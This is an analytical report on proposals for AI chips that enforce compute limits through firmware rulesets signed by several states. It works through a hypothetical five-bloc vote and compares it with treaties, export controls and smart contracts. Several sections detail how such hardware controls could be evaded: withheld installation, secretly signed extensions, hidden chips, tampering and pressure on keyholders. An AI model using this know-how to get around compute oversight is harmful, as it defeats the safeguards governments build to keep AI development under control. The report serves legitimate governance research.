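# Self-executing votes on AI chips compared with treaty decisions that states carry out

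## AI chips, signing keys and two ways to carry out a collective decision

When a group of states makes a self-executing decision on AI chips, the chips change their behaviour once enough of those states have signed it, and no government has to do anything further. Most decisions that states make together are compliance-dependent. They bind the states in law but have effect only if each government carries them out, which it can do late, in part or not at all.

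No multilateral system for self-executing decisions on AI chips appears to exist. The idea comes from design studies, mainly a three-part study that the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency commissioned. One part, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), describes a device that could enforce rules on an AI chip. Another, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), sets out how states might share control of the device.

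### Why governments look to the chips

An AI chip is a processor that does the arithmetic behind AI systems at very high speed. To train a large system, a developer links thousands of these chips in a data centre and runs them for weeks or months, adjusting the system's internal numbers until it performs well. Engineers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations it uses. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) reports that the largest training runs have grown more than fourfold a year over the last decade.

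Chips are physical objects, so whoever holds them can keep others from using them, whereas the other ingredients of AI, data and algorithms, are easy to copy and send abroad. The supply of chips also depends on very few firms. Nvidia designs most of them, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them, and the Dutch company ASML supplies critical machines. O'Gara and colleagues add that high-end data-centre AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023, so a rule about them would hardly affect ordinary electronics.

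Governments worry that advanced AI could help terrorists build weapons, speed up an arms race, or escape human control. Each of them also hesitates to hold back its own developers while rivals press on. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies*, quote US Vice President JD Vance on this point: asked whether the United States would pause if the risks became intolerable, he said he did not know, because China might not pause too. What is missing is assurance, a state's confidence that the other parties are in fact bound by the rule. With nuclear material, inspectors can get some of it by measuring how far a country has enriched its uranium. A computation leaves no physical trace, and an inspector who walks through a data centre cannot easily tell what the chips have been doing. Hence the interest in putting the check inside the chip. (Ammann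 also worked on the three-part study, so the article restates its case for a wider public and does not confirm it independently.)

Part of this has already been proposed at the national level. The Chip Security Act, a US bill that was new when Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse wrote in June 2025, would require advanced American AI chips to carry a mechanism that verifies their location, to combat smuggling. A single government would control that rule, and sharing the power to rewrite a chip's rules among several governments would be a much larger step.

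### Firmware, signatures and thresholds

Firmware is the low-level software that controls how a chip operates. Manufacturers update it to fix faults or add functions. Since anyone who can replace the firmware can control the chip, a well-designed chip checks an update's digital signature before installing it.

The signer first generates two mathematically linked numbers, a signing key that stays secret and a public key that the chip stores and anyone may know. To sign an update, the signer's computer condenses the file into a short fingerprint and combines it with the signing key to produce the signature. The chip computes the fingerprint of the file it has received and uses the public key to test whether the signature fits. If somebody has altered a single character of the file, the fingerprint changes and the test fails. Nobody knows a practical way to work out the signing key from the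 public key. A valid signature therefore proves that a holder of the signing key approved exactly this file, but not that a parliament agreed or that the holder was acting under orders.

Consumer devices already use related protections. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse mention the Secure Enclave in every iPhone, a subsystem that stores cryptographic keys and helps to keep unauthorised or corrupted apps from running. A single company controls this system. To spread control, an engineer can store several public keys in the chip and have it count the valid signatures on each update. With *n* keys and a threshold of *k*, the chip installs the update if at least *k* of the *n* holders have signed it, and otherwise keeps its current version.

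Petrie and colleagues build on this in their flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG. A tamper-resistant enclosure holds the AI chip and a second, "guarantee" processor, and all data and instructions entering or leaving the chip pass through this processor. Its firmware can contain a ruleset, a set of limits on computation that the governed chip enforces on itself. A ruleset might block any training run above a certain size unless the model has passed specified safety tests. Because a large run is spread over thousands of chips, the guarantee processors would exchange authenticated messages and add up their totals. If someone breaks into the enclosure, a separate mechanism erases the secret keys and, optionally, destroys the chip. FlexHEG is still a design, and Petrie and colleagues expect that a very secure version could take several years to develop.

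### Five blocs and one vote

From here on, this report uses a hypothetical example. Five blocs, A to E, each a major state or a group of states that acts as one, have agreed to govern their AI chips jointly. Each bloc holds one signing key. Every governed chip stores all five public keys and accepts a new ruleset if it carries four valid signatures. The current ruleset permits training runs of up to 10^25 FLOP, and the blocs are voting on whether to lower the limit to 10^24. A, B, C and D vote in favour and E votes against, so E is an "outvoted state", meaning a party bound by a decision it did not approve.

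The lower figure is a limit proposed in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Under its draft agreement, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training above 10^24 FLOP and would have to approve and monitor runs between 10^22 and 10^24. The paper estimates that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. In the example, E could train a model with that much compute before the vote but not afterwards.

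The example requires four signatures out of five, whereas Aarne and Petrie's basic configuration requires every one of a small set of major powers to sign, so each has a veto and none can be outvoted. The main alternative they discuss is voting by *k* of *n*. They doubt that major states would accept it, because the others could collude on a ruleset that slows down a type of chip or model which one state mainly uses. A state is safe from this only if it can block an update alone, which takes more than *n* − *k* votes (Aarne and Petrie write "at least", which is one vote short). In the example a state would need two votes, and E has one. Aarne and Petrie think states might still agree, because a supermajority could restrain a member that was becoming too powerful, and states that cannot foresee who that will be may find the bargain fair. The example uses the voting version because the difference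 between the two kinds of decision is clearest when a state has been outvoted.

### What happens after the vote

In the first case, the five blocs have an ordinary treaty and no signing keys, so the vote creates a legal duty. A government that means to honour it has to write the new limit into its own law, tell the data centres on its territory to obey, and check that they do. E's government, which voted against the limit, has to do the same, and the other four blocs have to find out whether it has. The draft by Scher and colleagues shows how much work this could involve. Their coalition would locate chips through intelligence agencies and domestic police, using supply-chain records, mandatory reporting, power monitoring, inspections and whistleblowers. It would impose sanctions and visa bans on violators and disrupt dangerous projects if necessary. They concede that the political will for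 such an agreement does not yet exist.

With signing keys, the same vote yields four signatures on a firmware update. The chips, including E's, check the signatures, load the new ruleset and then block any run above 10^24 FLOP. E's operators gain little time by ignoring the update, because each ruleset has an update lifetime, after which the chip needs a new ruleset or an extension.

| | Compliance-dependent decision | Self-executing decision |
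|---|---|---|
| What the vote produces | A legal duty for all five blocs | Four signatures on a firmware update |
| Who puts it into effect | Each government, through its own laws and officials | The chips, once they have checked the signatures |
| How E could resist | Delay, a narrow reading of the rule, lax inspection, open refusal | Late installation, tampering, computing on chips outside the arrangement |
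| What the other blocs must do | Detect failures and respond to them | Watch for tampering and for ungoverned chips |

The last row matters because self-execution does not remove the need for policing. Aarne and Petrie expect that a ruleset agreement would still need some tracking and inspection of chips, because tamper protection may fail if nobody supervises it and some misuse lies in what people do with a result, which a chip cannot detect. The difference for E's government is that a treaty decision takes effect on its territory only if its officials act, whereas the signed update would take effect unless they acted to prevent it.

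### Export controls under the Wassenaar Arrangement

Export controls, which now cover AI chips, are a working example of national implementation. They allow certain goods to leave a country only with a licence. The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of 42 states, including the United States, Russia and most EU members but not China, that maintains a common list of munitions and another of "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Its plenary normally meets once a year and decides by consensus. Each state then applies the lists through its own laws and alone decides whether to allow an export.

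In December 2025 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement removed underwater vision and light systems from the dual-use list because, according to the Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025), such systems no longer had military significance. Mondaq's *EU Tightens Controls On Emerging Technologies* (2026) reports that the European Commission adopted the matching change to the EU's list on 14 September 2026, after which the European Parliament and the Council had two months to object. The new list took effect on 20 November 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU export control list update* (2026). The EU list therefore still covered these goods for more than eleven months after every member of the Arrangement had agreed to release them. Norway, which is outside the EU but copies its list, then had to amend its own regulation. South Korea moved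 a little sooner. Yulchon's *Korea's Revised Export Control Of Strategic Items* (2026), a law firm's briefing, describes an amendment in force since 1 September 2026 that adopted about 80 list changes from the Arrangement and its three related regimes.

Nobody had opposed the change, so the delay seems to be a normal result of passing a decision through separate legal systems. Such delays are not new. *A guide to the Wassenaar Arrangement* (2013), by the campaign group Privacy International, explained that the lists had no binding legal force until states put them into national law. The EU had enacted the 2010 changes only in April 2012, and South African law still referred to the 2010 lists.

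*Dual-use and arms trade controls*, a review of 2025 by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), attributes the failure of several proposed controls to a Russian veto. It finds that a growing number of states, along with the EU, responded by adopting such controls themselves. The EU did this for AI chips. In 2025 it created a separate series of entries for items that its members had committed to control outside the consensus decisions, including chips with very high computing performance. The National Law Review reports that the 2026 update extended the series to less powerful chips designed for data centres. The regimes continue to make small updates.

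The Arrangement is only a partial parallel to the five blocs. It decides by consensus, so no member is outvoted, and it offers no evidence of how a state behaves when a majority overrules it. Its lists also do not create a full legal duty on their own. The Arrangement does show how much still has to happen before a common decision takes effect when each government must carry it out for itself, even when all of them agree.

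### Self-executing treaties and self-enforcing agreements

In constitutional law, a self-executing treaty is one that a country's courts apply directly, without new legislation. Export control has a close equivalent. Israel is not a member of the Wassenaar Arrangement, but Privacy International noted in 2013 that Israeli export law referred to the Arrangement's control lists "as periodically updated", so a change made in Vienna became Israeli law at once. The legislature did not have to act, but an official still had to refuse the licence, and a court might have to punish an exporter who shipped without one. A self-executing decision on chips would take effect without the official or the court.

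Economists call an agreement self-enforcing when each party keeps it because they would lose more than they gain by breaking it. The same hardware could support such an agreement without any self-execution. In what Aarne and Petrie call a verification-based agreement, the chips would only produce evidence of how their owners use them, without blocking any use. A state that broke the rules would expect the others to stop complying too. Petrie and colleagues argue that such an agreement lasts as long as each state expects to gain less from defecting than it would lose in security if the agreement collapsed.

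A self-executing decision does not require E to make this calculation at the time of the vote, because E's chips will apply the new limit whether or not E gains by it. But the calculation still matters in the longer run. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that a state that can make its own chips could start producing ungoverned ones and gradually leave. Whether it does depends on what it gains by staying.

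## From a vote to a change in the chip, and what governments still control

A, B, C and D have voted to lower the limit on training runs from 10^25 to 10^24 FLOP, and E has voted against. Before E's chips change, someone has to write the limit as code, four blocs have to sign the file, the file has to reach E's data centres, and the operators there have to install it. Most of the detail comes from Aarne and Petrie's appendix on updates and from Petrie and Aarne (2025), *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, the engineering part of the same study. Both describe designs, not working systems. E's government can still act at every step, but much of what it can do only delays the result or needs another bloc's help.

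### Writing the rule as code

A treaty can prohibit "dangerous" training and leave the meaning of "dangerous" to be argued over later, but a ruleset has to be a program that returns yes or no based on what the guarantee processor can measure. For the five blocs, the drafting looks easy because the new ruleset changes only one number. Measuring the size of a run is harder because thousands of chips share the work and exchange results.

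Petrie and Aarne sketch a method in which each guarantee processor keeps a log with one entry for every chip whose work could have influenced the data it holds. Each entry records how many operations that chip has performed. When one chip sends data to another, it also sends a copy of the log, and the receiving processor adds any new entries and replaces its own counts where the incoming ones are higher. Keeping separate entries prevents double counting. Suppose one chip performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to a second chip, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back. With a single running total, the first chip would add the incoming 3,000 to its own 2,000 and get 5,000, whereas separate entries give the correct total of 3,000. For a million chips, the log would take up about 30 megabytes, which is small compared with the gigabytes that such chips normally exchange.

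Data from outside the cluster is a weak point, because it may contain the results of an earlier run that is missing from the log. Petrie and Aarne suggest that an auditor could confirm where such data came from, or that the system could delay its use. They calculate that with a limit of 10^26 FLOP per run and a delay of three months, a developer who chained runs to reach 10^27 FLOP would need ten restarts and at least 30 months.

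The limit also applies only to training, and the same chips are used much of the time for other work, such as answering users' questions. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) expect that if a well-resourced state wanted to hide a training run, outsiders could hardly distinguish it from other work by measuring things such as power consumption. They think FlexHEG-type devices could help, for example by comparing the contents of a chip's memory with the work its operator has declared.

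A chip can, at least in principle, check the size of a computation but not its purpose. A model that finds faults in software is as useful to a thief as to a bank's security staff, and the chip performs the same operations to train it in both cases. Aarne and Petrie doubt that a program could ever decide from technical information alone whether an arbitrary computation is dangerous. They propose a compromise in which the ruleset blocks certain kinds of training outright, and states are expected to share verifiable test results for other powerful models. The second part depends on states complying, and officials have to read the results, judge them and respond. Such an agreement would therefore mix self-executing rules with ordinary obligations.

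Size is also an imperfect measure of danger. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a survey of 20 proposed mechanisms, Ansari (2026) points out that adapting an existing model to a new task typically takes less than 1% of the compute originally used to train it. Developers can also improve a model's answers by letting it compute for longer when it responds. E's chips could therefore enforce the 10^24 FLOP limit perfectly and still help to produce a model that the other blocs wanted to prevent.

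Before anyone signs, every government can influence which chips the text covers, which operations count, and which uses are exempt. This influence matters more than in an ordinary treaty, because a government that dislikes the wording cannot limit its effect later by reading it narrowly.

### Collecting the signatures

The keyholders of A, B, C and D now sign the file, which gives the chips the four signatures they require. In the test that Petrie and Aarne propose, a chip ignores unknown signers and counts each signer only once, so no bloc can add to the count by signing twice.

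Blocs can still block an update by withholding their signatures, but in this example it takes two of them. E's best chance is to persuade one of the other four not to sign. If D signs and later regrets it, D cannot restore the old limit by withdrawing its consent, as it might try to do under a treaty. It has to get three other blocs to join it in signing a further update that raises the limit again.

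E might also put pressure on a keyholder. A signature may depend on a handful of officials, whereas a treaty decision passes through ministries, legislatures and data-centre inspectors, and a hostile government would have to influence many of them to change the outcome. The chip checks only the signature, so one obtained by bribery or threats counts as much as any other. Each government will therefore want tight control over its own keyholder, and it keeps that control until the keyholder signs.

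The threshold itself can change. Petrie and Aarne suggest that a complete firmware revision might require a supermajority, while changing one number within an agreed range might need a smaller majority. Under such a rule, three blocs could have lowered the limit. An update could also change the list of authorised signers. Unless the original design prevented it, A, B, C and D could sign an update that removed E's key.

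### Delivery, installation and delay

E's government cannot keep the new ruleset out by cutting its data centres off from the internet. The signature protects the file however it is delivered, and an operator could carry it into an isolated building on a storage device. Petrie and Aarne also mention data diodes, links that physically let data pass in only one direction, so updates could come in without the risk of secrets going out.

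But nobody has to install the file once it is delivered. With most consumer devices, the manufacturer publishes an update and the owner decides when to install it. Petrie and Aarne consider this good enough if the chips only report on their own use, because each report would show which rules were in force. It is not good enough for a limit that E opposes, because E's operators could keep the old ruleset.

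Many devices already prevent a return to older firmware. The chip keeps a version number in protected memory and rejects firmware with a lower one. This stops owners from going back once they have installed the new ruleset, but it doesn't make them install it. Aarne and Petrie point out that a state could quietly wait until all the others had updated, and would then be the only one still able to exceed the new limit.

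Expiry closes this gap. Each signed ruleset has a set lifetime, three months in Aarne and Petrie's example, which a clock on the device tracks. Suppose the ruleset now in E's chips expires on 31 March and the four blocs sign the new one on 1 February. E's operators can go on training at up to 10^25 FLOP for two more months. On 1 April their chips stop working until somebody installs a valid ruleset, which will be the one with the lower limit. E's operators still have to install it themselves, and they do so because their expensive chips are unusable without it.

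Petrie and Aarne describe a variant in which the chip needs a fresh licence at regular intervals, and each licence specifies the oldest firmware version that may still run. The ruleset could then stay in place for years, and a new licence would end it only when the blocs had agreed on a successor.

In either version, the lifetime limits how long E can delay. This limit matters because two months may be enough to finish a large training run. A shorter lifetime would reduce the delay, but it would require operators to install updates and the blocs to produce valid signatures more often. Aarne and Petrie suggest lifetimes of about one month for the first versions, so that engineers could correct faults quickly, and longer ones once the firmware is stable. If AI developed very fast, the lifetimes might have to shrink again.

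### Expiry and the default outcome

The default outcome is what the chips do if no valid ruleset replaces the one that expires, and it determines who has to act. If the old ruleset stayed in force, E could keep the limit of 10^25 by doing nothing, and the vote would depend on E's cooperation, as a treaty decision does. If the chips lock down instead, E must act to keep computing.

However, chips stop when their ruleset runs out, whether one owner has refused a new one or the blocs have failed to agree on one. If the vote had gone three to two for a lower limit, there would be no new ruleset, and the chips of all five blocs would stop on 1 April, including those of the two blocs that were content with the old limit. Every bloc would come under pressure as the date approached, and a bloc with the power to prevent an agreement could use that pressure in negotiations.

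Other defaults lie between these two. The chips could revert to a baseline ruleset that permits only certain uses. Ansari describes a licensing scheme from the research organisation RAND in which a chip would drop to 1% of its normal performance when its licence expired. This would nearly stop a large training run, though small jobs could continue.

Aarne and Petrie keep lockdown as the default in their basic configuration but add a way to postpone it. A fraction of the signatories, such as a majority, can extend the lifetime of the current ruleset even when the full group cannot agree on a new one. After a three-to-two vote, any three of the five blocs could keep the 10^25 limit in force for another three months.

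Extensions also carry a risk, because two valid rulesets may exist at the same time. Aarne and Petrie imagine that all signatories approve a stricter ruleset, and that one of them then secretly signs an extension of the old one and loads it onto chips in some of its data centres. Those chips would verify the signature and continue under the old limit, because they would have no way to detect that a newer ruleset existed.

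How serious this is depends on how many signatures an extension needs. The table shows the effect for the five blocs, assuming a new ruleset still requires four.

| Signatures needed for an extension | Blocs that must refuse in order to prevent one | Blocs that must have signed both the new ruleset and an extension of the old one for the two to conflict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | at least 1 |
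| 3 | 3 | at least 2 |
| 4 | 2 | at least 3 |
| 5 | 1 | at least 4 |

If a new ruleset needs signatures from *k* of *n* blocs and an extension needs *m*, preventing an extension takes *n* − *m* + 1 refusals, and the two documents can conflict only if at least *k* + *m* − *n* blocs sign both. If one signature were enough for an extension, E could extend the old limit alone and undo the vote's effect on its own chips. If all five blocs had to sign, E could not do this, but any single bloc could let every chip lock down by refusing. With a majority of three, a lockdown would take three refusals, and E could keep the old limit only with secret help from two blocs that had just signed the new one.

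Aarne and Petrie consider two further remedies. Chips could report remotely which ruleset they are running, though an owner might claim that some had been lost in transit and so could not report. Each signing key could also sit inside a guarantee processor that numbers everything it signs and cannot approve two rulesets for the same period. They leave the details of the second remedy to future research. Without something like it, an honest bloc would find it hard to clear itself of suspicion. As Petrie and Aarne note, anyone can show a signature to prove that a bloc signed a file, but proving that it did not would probably require evidence from every device that holds its key.

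### Ungoverned chips, new factories and withdrawal

All of this applies only to chips that contain a guarantee processor, and for years most chips would not. Petrie and Aarne estimate that building the new hardware into all leading designs would take one to four years, and that the previous generation would remain useful for training the most advanced models for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. The total is 3.7 to 7.9 years from when manufacturers begin. During that time, E could run a training job of 10^25 FLOP on its older chips regardless of the vote, unless the agreement also required it to register those chips or shut them down.

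E could also keep chips that nobody else knows about. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides enforcement into three tasks: keeping monitored chips within the rules, bringing newly made chips under monitoring, and finding hidden ones. It concludes that finding hidden chips is the first task to fail as the amount of compute needed for a violation falls. It cites figures from the research institute Epoch AI showing that 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips can be traced to a company, while hundreds of thousands to millions have no known owner. Satellites reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones.

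When the blocs vote to lower the limit, they make this task harder, because somebody could then break the limit in a smaller facility. A run of 10^24 FLOP needs a tenth as many chips as a run of 10^25 FLOP over the same period.

Making new chips in secret is a much weaker option. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that hidden factories for advanced AI chips are infeasible today because the plants are too large and complex. Even if E made its own processors, it would also need fast memory, which only three firms make. E could build an industry openly, but this would take years and the other blocs would see it. Aarne and Petrie note that no state now has a complete domestic supply chain for the most advanced chips, and that an agreement might deliberately keep it that way. Estimates of how long this will last differ widely. Ansari cites one analyst who places Chinese chip manufacturing "generations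 behind" in key segments and another who finds recent Chinese chips approaching parity with Western designs.

E can also formally withdraw. This would end its legal duties, as with any treaty, but would not lift the restrictions on the chips it already owns. Those chips would keep enforcing their current ruleset until it expired, and would then need an update signed by the remaining blocs. E would have to replace them to get its computing power back. Aarne and Petrie count this among the main advantages of a ruleset, because the others would have time to react. E might instead try to tamper with the chips, so Ansari thinks a realistic standard is that tampering should leave evidence inspectors can find.

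The ruleset only limits what chips may compute and cannot require anyone to compute anything, so every government remains fully free to restrict computing further. E, or any other bloc, can impose stricter limits at home, close a data centre or cut off its electricity without asking for a signature.

### The dispute over treaties on a blockchain

Scholars of international relations have already debated whether code could bind states when money is at stake. A blockchain is a record that many computers hold jointly, so that no single participant can secretly alter it. A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that carries out a transaction when its conditions are met.

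Reinsberg (2020), in *Fully-automated liberalism?*, expects smart contracts to widen cooperation between states, mainly by removing doubt about enforcement. In his climate policy example, each state would deposit money when it adopted an emissions target, and if it missed the target, the contract would pay the deposit to people who had planted trees. A new government that abandoned its predecessor's promise would lose the money. He also describes contracts that execute once a quorum of participants has signed, which is very close to the signing threshold in a governed chip.

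Lehmann (2025), in *Smart treaties*, replies by working through how two hostile states might build such a contract. They agree that an aggressor will pay its victim. One of them then reports an attack and the other denies it. The contract can use only information on the blockchain, so an arbiter whom both states trust has to record there what happened, and the outcome depends on that arbiter's judgement. If sensors supplied the information instead, whoever controls them would become the arbiter. The contract also cannot take money from a national treasury. It can pay out only what it already holds, so both states have to deposit the full penalty in advance and in cryptocurrency, whose value may collapse. Lehmann concludes that a smart treaty is little more than an escrow account with extra risks, and that truly automatic enforcement is unlikely.

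Neither author tests anything. Their disagreement is also narrower than it first appears. Reinsberg concedes that states would have to deposit money and that the contract would need outside information. He also accepts that a blockchain is no more effective than ordinary international law when a transaction needs enforcement in the real world, and Lehmann quotes this with approval. They differ mainly on whether sensors and betting markets could supply that information without a trusted arbiter. Lehmann has the better case, because a market that settles bets about an invasion also needs somebody to establish whether the invasion took place.

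Some of these objections no longer apply when the chip being governed also enforces the rule. A chip that blocks a training run does not have to collect a penalty, so nobody needs to deposit funds or trust a cryptocurrency. If the rule limits the size of a training run, the guarantee processor observes the computation directly, so no arbiter has to establish what happened. An arbiter is still needed if the rule refers to the computation's purpose or requires someone to confirm where outside data came from.

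A ruleset can restrict only governed chips, just as a smart contract can seize only deposited money, so a state with many ungoverned chips resembles one that has deposited very little. The chips are the weaker arrangement in one respect. Lehmann sees the main advantage of a smart treaty as keeping the funds outside any nation's jurisdiction, whereas a state's chips are in buildings on its own territory, under the control of its own police.

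Lehmann's warning about keys applies almost unchanged. Whoever steals a key can sign with it, and nobody can reset a lost one. In the five-bloc example, if one key is lost, the other four blocs must all agree to pass a new ruleset, and if two are lost, no new ruleset can pass. As long as four keys survive, the blocs can sign an update that replaces the fifth, which a fixed smart contract doesn't allow. Reinsberg himself objects that a contract that executes automatically has to provide for every contingency in advance, although states often want room to adapt. Updating the ruleset every few months partly answers this objection, but the chips still apply it as written between revisions.

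### How far the technology has come

In April 2026 Ansari rated the 20 mechanisms on a four-step scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative", using published literature rather than new tests. Data-centre inspections received the highest rating. Counting operations on the chip, verifiable claims from FlexHEG devices and hardware off-switches all received the third rating, for mechanisms that need research and development and have no working prototype. Joint control by several parties through cryptographic signatures received the lowest rating. Ansari found no prototype for it and listed basic open questions, such as how to manage the keys, who selects the signatories and what happens when one of them does not respond. Most proposals for joint control concern permission for single training runs, but others cover operating licences that several governments would have to approve, which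 is close to what the five blocs do.

Some of the parts already exist. Nvidia's H100 chip checks the signature on its firmware at start-up and has counters that record how many operations it performs. But Nvidia built these features for commercial customers and for debugging, not to withstand an owner with the resources of a state. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would take 18 months to four years to develop the new chips, and that it would take four more years for enough of them to be in use.

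Earlier assessments were more hopeful about the first of these stages. In November 2024 Scher and Thiergart thought that engineers could probably design and test one version of FlexHEG in less than two years and then add it to existing chips, though they found that the vast majority of the verification methods they reviewed needed years of work. Seventeen months later Ansari still found no working prototype. Petrie and Aarne proposed spending 10 to 100 million dollars on development. They wanted large-scale deployment by 2027, in time for the data centres that companies planned to build before 2030, but the 2027 target now looks very hard to meet.

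*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that adoption, not technical feasibility, is the main limit on governance through hardware, and suggests that development banks or special funds could pay for governed chips in public services such as hospitals and schools. The claim that adoption is the main limit is more plausible for chips that only verify how their owners use them than for chips whose rules several governments can rewrite, where both obstacles are serious. Ansari rates remote disablement as a research problem technically and as speculative politically, because many states would not accept a foreign power switching off their chips.

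Governments may also have too little time to carry out the idea. They could require a guarantee processor in every advanced AI chip only while a few firms make nearly all of those chips, and Ansari expects the research and deployment to take about as long as that concentration is likely to last.

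## What states use noncompliance for

Suppose the vote on the 10^24 FLOP limit had created only a treaty duty for E. E's government could obey or withdraw, but it would probably look for something in between. It could promise a law and let the bill sit in a parliamentary committee, apply the limit only to new data centres, or send inspectors who don't check carefully. These are forms of noncompliance, a state's failure to carry out a decision that binds it. A self-executing decision would remove most of these options. How much E would lose depends on what governments use noncompliance for.

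### Between obeying and leaving

A government that has lost a vote abroad has to explain the result at home. If E's ministers halt a national training project on the day the limit takes effect, their opponents can say that foreigners now run E's industry. If the ministers delay, they can tell voters that they are resisting and tell the other blocs that a law is on its way. Both claims may remain believable for a year or two, and voters never see a clear moment of defeat.

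By refusing to comply, E also shows the other blocs how strongly it objects. Any government can claim to object strongly, because complaining has almost no consequences. A government that accepts a lawsuit, trade retaliation or a damaged reputation shows that its claim is sincere. Its vote can't show this, since a mild objection and a desperate one each count as one vote against.

Delay is useful if a government expects circumstances to change. If E's ministers think the blocs will raise the limit again within a year, they lose little by delaying compliance and avoid the large loss of breaking up a research team. E also remains a member while it delays, so it can vote on the next ruleset, see the others' reports and quietly return to compliance. All of this would be much harder after a withdrawal.

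E resists because it was outvoted, but a state that voted for a decision can also come to regret it. Suppose D signs the lower limit in February. In June it elects a new government, or one of its companies finds a method that is useful only above 10^24 FLOP, and D now wants what E wanted. Under a unanimity rule, as in Aarne and Petrie's basic configuration, E could have vetoed the limit, but D would still be bound because it cannot take back its signature on a ruleset. Under a treaty, D could carry out the decision slowly or badly, as E would.

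### Accident or choice

Governments seldom admit to delaying on purpose, and an overworked ministry can cause the same delay as a defiant one. Scholars disagree about whether overwork or defiance is more common. In *On Compliance*, Chayes and Chayes (1993) argue that states rarely set out to break a treaty and that most apparent violations have one of three other causes.

One cause of noncompliance is ambiguity. GATT, the trade agreement that preceded the World Trade Organization (WTO), prohibited import quotas. When American steelmakers demanded protection, the Nixon administration arranged for Japanese producers to limit their sales "voluntarily", and lawyers could argue either way about whether this broke the rule. Another cause is limited capacity. Four years after governments signed the Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, only about half the members had fully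 reported their consumption, mostly because developing countries lacked the expertise to collect the figures. The third cause is time, since a whole industry cannot make the changes a treaty requires all at once.

Chayes and Chayes say that nobody can verify how far states comply with treaties in general, so they adopt a tendency to comply as a working assumption. They support it by arguing that officials follow rules by habit and that negotiators spend years fitting a treaty to their countries' interests. If noncompliance is still widespread, they suspect that the original bargain did not reflect the interests of those bound by it.

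Chayes and Chayes also accept that some violations are deliberate and that treaties can survive them. The ABM Treaty, which limited American and Soviet missile defences, allowed early-warning radars only on the edge of a country's territory. The Soviet Union built one near Krasnoyarsk, about 700 kilometres from the nearest border. The United States protested for years and refused to move forward on new agreements until the issue was resolved, but it never seriously considered withdrawing from the treaty. The Soviet government eventually admitted the breach and agreed to remove the radar. Chayes and Chayes compare this tolerance to American highway policing, where officers leave alone drivers who go about ten miles an hour over the limit, as many commonly do. On this view, the parties to a treaty need an acceptable level of compliance, which may be well short of perfect.

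Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) reply, in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, that states may have a good compliance record only because they chose easy rules. They therefore ask how "deep" a treaty is, meaning how far it moves states from what they would have done without it.

The model has two states with tariffs of 100%. Both gain if both cut their tariffs, but each gains more if it cheats while the other keeps its promise. As the cuts get larger, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of cooperating. The only penalty for cheating is that the other state suspends the treaty. A cut of 5% needs the threat of a two-period suspension, and even the threat of permanent suspension cannot support a cut of more than about 37%. These figures depend on assumptions about what each state wants, but more generally, the more a rule demands, the stronger the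 enforcement it needs.

Downs and colleagues assemble suggestive evidence that states comply without enforcement mainly when a treaty asks little of them. SALT II, a US-Soviet arms agreement with little enforcement, allowed the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70%. Most of the cuts in ozone-destroying chemicals came before states had ratified the Montreal Protocol. Where a treaty did demand a lot, states cheated knowingly. The great powers' Washington naval treaty of the 1920s limited battle cruisers converted into aircraft carriers to 33,000 tons, a limit that left little room for misunderstanding, yet two American carriers came out closer to 36,000. Three arms treaties from the end of the Cold War seem to count against the argument, since they made deep cuts without enforcement provisions. Downs and colleagues doubt that these cuts were as deep as they look, because they are measured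 against the arms production of a Soviet system that no longer exists. They concede that nobody can directly observe how much a state gains by cheating, so the evidence does not settle the matter.

They also suggest that governments leave themselves room to cheat. In trade, political leaders know that a recession or a new foreign competitor could make protection irresistible, but they cannot predict when. So they set penalties high enough to deter constant violations but low enough that a government in serious trouble can accept them. The treaty then works as if it had an escape clause, even when its text contains none.

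If Chayes and Chayes are right, self-execution would mainly prevent accidental noncompliance among the five blocs, because the chips would apply each number on time without a ministry having to act. It would also enforce the number in unusual cases where the other parties would have forgiven noncompliance. If Downs and colleagues are right, self-execution would remove the option not to comply, which governments value and have deliberately kept open. Their account seems the better guide to a limit on training, because such a limit would make E depart sharply from what it would otherwise do, and a state that can run frontier data centres can surely order their operators to comply. Much of E's noncompliance would therefore be deliberate.

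Oil tankers provide a partial precedent for building a rule into equipment. From 1954 to 1978, international rules limited how much oil a tanker could discharge at sea, but tankers discharged three to thirty times the legal amount. In 1978 governments agreed to require separate tanks for ballast water, so that ships would no longer need to fill their oil tanks with seawater and pump it out again. According to a study that Downs and colleagues discuss, compliance with the equipment rule was almost perfect, even though the tanks were expensive and took up cargo space. Port officials still had to enforce the rule by detaining ships without a certificate, which cost the owner about $20,000 a day. The precedent is also limited because the rule constrained shipowners, who had no vote, whereas a chip ruleset would constrain the governments that vote on it.

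### Why the other parties let it pass

Quiet noncompliance works only if the other parties tolerate it, and they often have their own reasons to. Levy (2017) examines those reasons in *Book-Smart, Not Street-Smart*, a critique of smart contracts that draws on decades of research into how people use ordinary contracts.

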